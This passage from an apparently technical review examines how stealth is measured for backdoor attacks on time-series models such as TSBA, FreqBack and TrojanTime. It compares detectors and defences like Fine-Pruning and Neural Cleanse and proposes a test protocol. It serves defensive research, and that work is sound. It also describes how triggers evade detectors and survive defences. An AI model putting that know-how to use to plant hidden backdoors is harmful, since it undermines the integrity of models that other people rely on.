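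A spectral detector should therefore compare the level at each frequency with what is normal for that frequency, which is equivalent to checking prediction residuals. This test would take little compute to run on the triggers of TSBA and FreqBack, but no paper on attacks against time-series classifiers appears to report a detection rate for it.

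## How stealth has been measured

Backdoor papers use "stealth" to mean different things. Jiang and colleagues measure it by the size of TSBA's triggers. Huang and colleagues treat high clean accuracy as the sign of a stealthy backdoor. Liu and colleagues, who attack forecasting models with TDBA, use the forecast error at the time steps and channels that the attacker did not target. This error doesn't measure whether anyone would notice the trigger. On PEMS03, a traffic dataset, it was 15.7 for triggers made of fixed random numbers and 17.5 and 18.5 for the two versions of TDBA, so the random triggers counted as stealthier.

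An attack can be stealthy in at least five ways, and success in one doesn't imply success in another. The table shows the evidence for each from three of the main papers.

| Meaning of stealth | TSBA | FreqBack | TrojanTime |
|---|---|---|---|
| The series looks normal to a person | Selected plots | Selected plots | None |
| The series passes a statistical check | Trigger size and selected spectra, no detector | Trigger spectra, no detector | None |
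| Clean accuracy stays high | Measured | Measured | Measured |
| The model contains no visible trace | Attention maps for one series | Saliency maps for selected series | Channel responses on one dataset |
| The backdoor survives a defence | Three defences | Three defences | The authors' own defence |

For TimeTrojan, Ding and colleagues measured clean accuracy too, though the retest described earlier found larger losses.

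Clean accuracy is the only one of the five that all these papers measure, and it is a weak test of stealth. A victim who downloads a model rarely has an unpoisoned copy to compare it with. Even if the victim knows what accuracy to expect, a small loss can go unnoticed on a small test set. On Epilepsy, with 55 test series and an expected accuracy of 95%, the standard deviation from chance alone is about three percentage points. On ElectricDevices, with 7,711 test series, it is only half a point.

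### What the plots show

Jiang and colleagues base their claim that TSBA is invisible mainly on plots of three series. Two are the ECG5000 and Earthquakes series from the discussion of spectra above, and the third is a BirdChicken series under TSBA and two simpler attacks. They don't explain how they chose these series, and readers can't tell whether they are typical.

The BirdChicken example is probably not typical. Jiang and colleagues applied each trigger at its normal strength and in a stronger version, and only TSBA's two triggers changed the network's prediction. But power-line noise had an ASR of 72% to 80% on this dataset, so it should have worked on most series. The example makes TSBA's advantage over the noise look larger than it was.

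For the same series, Jiang and colleagues also show attention maps made with Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to estimate how much each part of the input contributed to a prediction. The maps for the simpler triggers look much like the map for the clean series, while TSBA's trigger changes the map in several places. They present this as an explanation of why TSBA works, but it is also evidence against TSBA's stealth, because a defender could look for such visible changes in the network's attention.

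Huang and colleagues plot triggers on Eye, a set of brain-wave recordings, and conclude that FreqBack changes fewer positions, and by smaller amounts, than other attacks do. They don't give the average size of the changes or the number of positions changed to support this.

### Tests with people

None of the papers on TSBA, FreqBack, TrojanTime and TDBA reports showing triggered series to independent viewers.

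*TSFool*, a paper on adversarial examples, includes a test in which 65 volunteers answered two sets of seven questions. Each question in the first set showed an altered series with groups of series from two classes, its original class and the class the network predicted after the alteration. The volunteers judged five of the seven altered series to be closer to the original class. Each question in the second set showed two altered versions of the same series, one made by TSFool and one by PGD, next to a group from the original class. The volunteers judged TSFool's version to fit the group better in all seven cases.

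If the volunteers had no real preference, at least five of seven cases would still favour the original class about 23% of the time. Seven out of seven would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, so the second set is stronger evidence that TSFool's series look more normal than PGD's. The size of the changes alone could explain this preference, because PGD's were about five times as large as TSFool's on average in the paper's main experiments.

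The task was also easier for an altered series to pass than a real inspection, because the volunteers only compared series with classes and did not have to judge whether a series had been tampered with. An altered heartbeat could be closer to "normal" than to "abnormal" and still have an obvious kink.

### Distance from the class

The volunteers were testing the ratio of class distances described earlier, which its designers call the Camouflage Coefficient. Suppose an attack changes a series from class i into x′, and the network now assigns it to class j. *TSFool* defines the coefficient as

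C(x′) = (‖x′ − m_i‖ / d_i) / (‖x′ − m_j‖ / d_j).

Here m_i is the average of all test series in class i, and d_i is their average distance from m_i.

For example, suppose the altered series is 3 units from the centre of its original class, whose members are on average 2 units from that centre, and 8 units from the centre of the predicted class, whose members are on average 4 units from theirs. Then C = (3/2)/(8/4) = 0.75. If C is above one, the series fits the predicted class better than its original class, so the network's answer is no longer surprising and the attack has partly failed.

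Over ten UCR datasets, TSFool had the lowest average coefficient of ten attacks, at 0.81. PGD scored 0.99 and FGSM 1.08. A transfer attack, which builds its examples on a substitute network, had the highest, at 1.20. Yet Wang and colleagues name it as one of only three attacks whose changes are basically imperceptible in a plotted example from ECG200. This is only one example, but it suggests that an attack can have a high coefficient and still be hard to see.

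One reason is that the coefficient ignores the order of the time steps. Shuffling the time steps of every series in the same way would leave all the distances, and so every coefficient, unchanged. A smooth trigger and a jagged one therefore get different coefficients only if they affect the distances differently.

The coefficient is also harder to interpret for backdoor triggers, because a small trigger hardly moves the series and the value mostly reflects where the clean series already was. If the series in the example started 2.9 units from its own centre and 8.1 from the other, its coefficient was 0.72 before the attack, and the trigger raised it by only 0.03. Backdoor studies that use the coefficient should report this increase as well as the final value. The coefficient could still help check poisoned training data by measuring how far each relabelled series is from the class on its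 label.

### Why one failed detector proves little

The anomaly detector USAD did little better than guessing when Liu and colleagues tested it on TDBA's triggers. They take this as confirmation that TDBA is highly stealthy.

The result would mean more if Liu and colleagues had shown that USAD could detect an obvious trigger in the same data. The fixed random triggers they used as a baseline in their main experiments would have been suitable, but they report USAD results only for TDBA and BackTime, so the detector may have been too weak for these datasets.

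The scoring may also have understated the detector's performance. In the poisoned training data, TDBA inserts both a trigger and a target pattern that the model should learn to forecast. The evaluation counted only the time steps with triggers as anomalies, so if USAD flagged a target pattern, this was scored as a false alarm, even though it would have helped a defender. With the settings used, these patterns could cover up to about a fifth of all time steps.

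A trigger's measured stealth can depend heavily on the detector. Suppose a model predicts 100 channels, and its errors are independent with a standard deviation of 1. A trigger shifts 30 of the channels by 0.3 for four time steps. A detector that adds up the squared errors of all channels at a single time step would have an AUC of about 0.55. A detector given the affected channels and the direction of each shift could combine the errors over all four steps and reach 0.99.

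Most defenders don't know the trigger in advance, so the second figure is an upper limit. But the gap between the two figures shows why a low AUC from a general detector is weak evidence of how detectable a trigger is. The residual and entropy detectors described earlier might do better, because they use more of what we know about ordinary signals.

### The dispute over Fine-Pruning

Stealth can also mean that a backdoor survives a defence. Jiang and colleagues found that Fine-Pruning, which prunes the network and then repairs it with further training, barely affected TSBA. But when Huang and colleagues retested the attack, Fine-Pruning removed much of the backdoor.

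| | Jiang and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | One convolutional network (FCN) | Average of five networks |
| Training data with a trigger | 10% | 50% |
| Datasets | 13 | 7 |
| Share of the network pruned | 30% | 30% |
| Average fall in ASR | 3.0 points | 42.2 points |
| Average fall in clean accuracy | 2.8 points | 9.9 points |

Both columns are for the version of TSBA in which the attacker trains the classifier and there is a single target class. When the victim trained the classifier, Jiang and colleagues found a slightly larger fall in ASR, of 2.9 to 7.9 points depending on the dataset.

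In the retest, the ASR fell from 92.9% to 37.6% on Epilepsy and from 90.3% to 36.8% on Eye. Both rates are still higher than ordinary misclassification would produce. On Eye, which has two classes, the repaired networks misclassified 17.5% of clean series, about half the remaining ASR, so the defence weakened the backdoor but probably didn't remove it.

The disagreement can't be due only to different datasets. Both groups used UWave, though they split it into training and test data differently, and the ASR fell by 3.7 points in one study and 43.6 points in the other.

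The pruning may also have been harsher in the retest. It reduced average clean accuracy from 76% to 51%, and to 29.5% on UWave, before Huang and colleagues repaired the networks with ten more epochs of training. A network that has to relearn much of its task has more opportunity to lose the backdoor. But this can't be the full explanation either, because on Climate, clean accuracy recovered to within about seven points of its original value while the ASR stayed 40 points lower.

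The type of network may also matter. Huang and colleagues pruned individual weights instead of whole neurons in the recurrent and attention-based networks. They report only averages over all five networks, so we can't check whether the backdoor remained in the convolutional ones after pruning, as it did in the FCN. The higher poisoning rate is a less likely cause, since more triggered examples should make a backdoor harder to remove.

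Jiang and colleagues tested the defences on an FCN but calculated the changes in ASR from their main results, which cover a TCN, a ResNet and an LSTM but not an FCN. Many of the changes for their fixed block of extreme values exactly equal the TCN's ASR, so the TCN was probably the baseline. This mismatch hardly affects the conclusion for the attacker-trained version of TSBA, because its ASR after Fine-Pruning was still at least 92% on every dataset and so fell by at most 8 percentage points. For the victim-trained version, the true fall could be much larger than the reported one.

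They also write that TSBA's ASR stays above 80% under all three of their defences. Their tables contradict this for the victim-trained version, which had an ASR of 72.5% against the TCN on UWave before any defence.

The two groups agree more closely on Neural Cleanse. Jiang and colleagues found that the defence cut TSBA's ASR by less than six points. Huang and colleagues tested it on 15 combinations of dataset and network, and it identified TSBA's target class in only four. In one of those four, the ASR was still 100% after the defence.

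Adversarial Neuron Pruning removes the neurons most sensitive to small disturbances. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, it reduced the attack success rate of power-line noise to below 10%, but lowered TSBA's by at most about nine percentage points. Huang and colleagues did not test this defence. Because Fine-Pruning performed so differently in the two studies, this result needs retesting too.

### Traces inside the network

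A defender with access to the model can look for the backdoor directly. Dong and colleagues did this for TrojanTime by comparing how strongly each channel of an InceptionTime network responded to clean and triggered series from Coffee, a two-class dataset. Some channels responded very differently to triggered series when the attack had worked, especially in the last layers, but there was no significant difference when it had failed.

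The failed attacks serve as a control because they suggest that the difference came from the learned backdoor, not just from unusual input. But the comparison covers one network on one dataset, with large, easily visible triggers. A small, smooth trigger might produce a weaker response.

Dong and colleagues built a defence on this observation. It sorts the series by how strongly the last layers respond to them and sets aside the top 5% as suspicious. It then continues training with the loss

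ℓ(clean series) − α · ℓ(suspicious series).

The minus sign rewards the network for getting the suspicious labels wrong, so the network unlearns the link between trigger and class. The weight α falls from 10 to 1 over 20 epochs, so the unlearning is strongest at the beginning.

The defence worked well on the two larger of the four datasets tested. The average ASR fell from 74.9% to 15.1% on ECG5000 and from 48.6% to 2.5% on TwoPatterns. Clean accuracy stayed almost the same on ECG5000 and rose by 7.5 points on TwoPatterns. On BirdChicken, the ASR was still 53.3%. Dong and colleagues attribute such failures to training sets of about 20 series, where 5% is only one series.

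On Coffee, the average ASR fell from 76.9% to 29.5%, but clean accuracy also fell, from 83.9% to 54.2%. In two cases, the ASR was zero and clean accuracy was 46.4%, or 13 of 28 test series. A network that always output the non-target class would get the same scores, so the defence seems to have removed the backdoor by making the classifier useless.

This defence also doesn't match the attack it is supposed to stop. The defender needs triggered series to set aside, but an attacker using TrojanTime trains on pseudo-data and never puts a trigger in the victim's dataset. Dong and colleagues found the 5% cutoff effective when 10% of the data carried triggers. That setup fits a victim who has collected poisoned data, or recorded attacks while the model was in use, better than one who has only downloaded a tampered model.

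### Quiet in one place, loud in another

Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026), in *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, provide the most systematic comparison of these kinds of evidence, though only for images. They measured the traces of ten backdoor attacks in three places, which they call spaces:

- Input space is the image itself, where they measured how much the trigger changed the pixels and the overall appearance.
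- Feature space is the network's internal description of an image just before it chooses a class. They measured whether triggered and clean images form separate groups there.
- Parameter space is the network's weights and channels, where they measured whether a few channels respond strongly to the trigger or have unusual influence on later layers.

The table gives one measure from each space for four attacks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. BadNets adds a visible patch, while BppAttack slightly reduces the number of colour levels. Adap-Patch is designed to keep triggered images close to clean ones inside the network, and Grond is designed to avoid conspicuous channels. In every column except ASR, a lower number means the attack leaves a smaller trace.

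| Attack | ASR | Change to the image (L2 norm) | Separation of groups (silhouette score) | Largest channel response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 2.84 | 0.51 | 3.9 |
| BppAttack | 99.8% | 0.53 | 0.50 | 8.5 |
| Adap-Patch | 92.2% | 6.77 | 0.05 | 3.9 |
| Grond | 92.9% | 1.62 | 0.44 | 2.4 |

BppAttack changes the image about a fifth as much as BadNets, but triggered images form an equally separate group inside the network, and the largest channel response is twice as strong. Adap-Patch almost eliminates the separate group at the cost of the largest change to the image. (It poisoned 0.3% of the training images and the others 5%, which accounts for only part of this difference, because BadNets scored 0.36 at the lower rate.)

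Tajalli and colleagues calculated how well different measures agreed on the ranking of attacks across 76 combinations of attack, dataset and poisoning rate, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. The average agreement within datasets was 0.69 between two input-space measures, but −0.09 between input and feature space and −0.28 between input and parameter space. How hard a trigger is to see therefore barely predicts how easily a defender could find it inside the model. No attack left the smallest trace in all three spaces.

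They also warn that a failed backdoor can look stealthy, because triggered images stay mixed with clean ones if the network never learned the trigger. The attack with the smallest trace in each space stayed the same when they excluded attacks with an ASR below 60% or 80%, but some of these attacks had only one successful run left at the 80% limit.

The numbers don't apply to time series because all ten attacks target images, some of the input measures model how people see pictures, and the rankings changed with the type of network. For the feature-space measures, the rank correlation was 0.73 between the two convolutional networks but only 0.35 between a convolutional network and a transformer. The channel measures apply only to convolutional networks, so an LSTM would need different ones.

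The general result probably carries over to time series, because it doesn't depend on pixels. A small change to a heartbeat recording can produce a strong response in a late layer, and TSBA trains its generator and classifier to produce that response. Nobody has measured the stealth of a time-series attack in all three spaces.

One of their methods would be particularly useful for time series. For each channel, they divide the response to the trigger in the backdoored network by the response in an unpoisoned one:

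R = average ‖â(x′) − â(x)‖ / average ‖a(x′) − a(x)‖.

Here x′ is the triggered version of x, and â and a are the channel's outputs in the backdoored and unpoisoned networks. If the responses in these networks are 6 and 5, R is 1.2, and the trigger is a large disturbance that any network would react to. If they are 6 and 0.5, R is 12, and poisoning has made the channel far more sensitive. R would show how much of the response Dong and colleagues observed came from the backdoor.

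### A test protocol for time series

A stealth test for a time-series backdoor could proceed as follows:

1. State who trains the model, what share of the data carries triggers and what the victim can inspect. Measure the triggers used in training and in the final attack separately. Some of the image attacks used triggers in the final attack that were about three times as large as those in training.
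2. Use datasets with at least several hundred test series, and include both smooth and noisy signals. ECG5000 and ElectricDevices are large enough, but BirdChicken is not. Repeat the training from several random starting points.
3. Check that there is a backdoor to hide. Leave target-class series out of the ASR, report balanced accuracy, and run the same attack on an unpoisoned network. Don't count a low-ASR attack as stealthy.
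4. Show single series, without their originals, to people who know the kind of signal. Choose the series at random, add triggers to half of them and ask which ones someone has altered. About 200 independent judgements are enough to tell 60% correct from guessing, but repeated judgements by the same person are not independent, so the test needs more in practice. If the attacker poisons training data, show the false labels too.
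5. Include an obvious trigger, such as the sawtooth of power-line noise, in both the human test and the detector tests. If people or detectors miss that one, their failure to notice the new trigger means nothing.
6. Run several kinds of detector, including one based on prediction residuals, one that compares each frequency with its normal level, and one that has seen examples of the trigger. Report how many triggered series each detects when it wrongly flags 1% of clean ones.
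7. Measure whether triggered and clean series form separate groups inside the network, and compare channel responses with those of an unpoisoned network.
8. Apply each defence at several strengths to the same network whose ASR was measured beforehand, and plot the remaining ASR against clean accuracy. Use the original fixed trigger or generator for the main result, and report separately what happens if the attacker computes new triggers after the defence. Give the results for each network, so that others can find out why two studies disagree.
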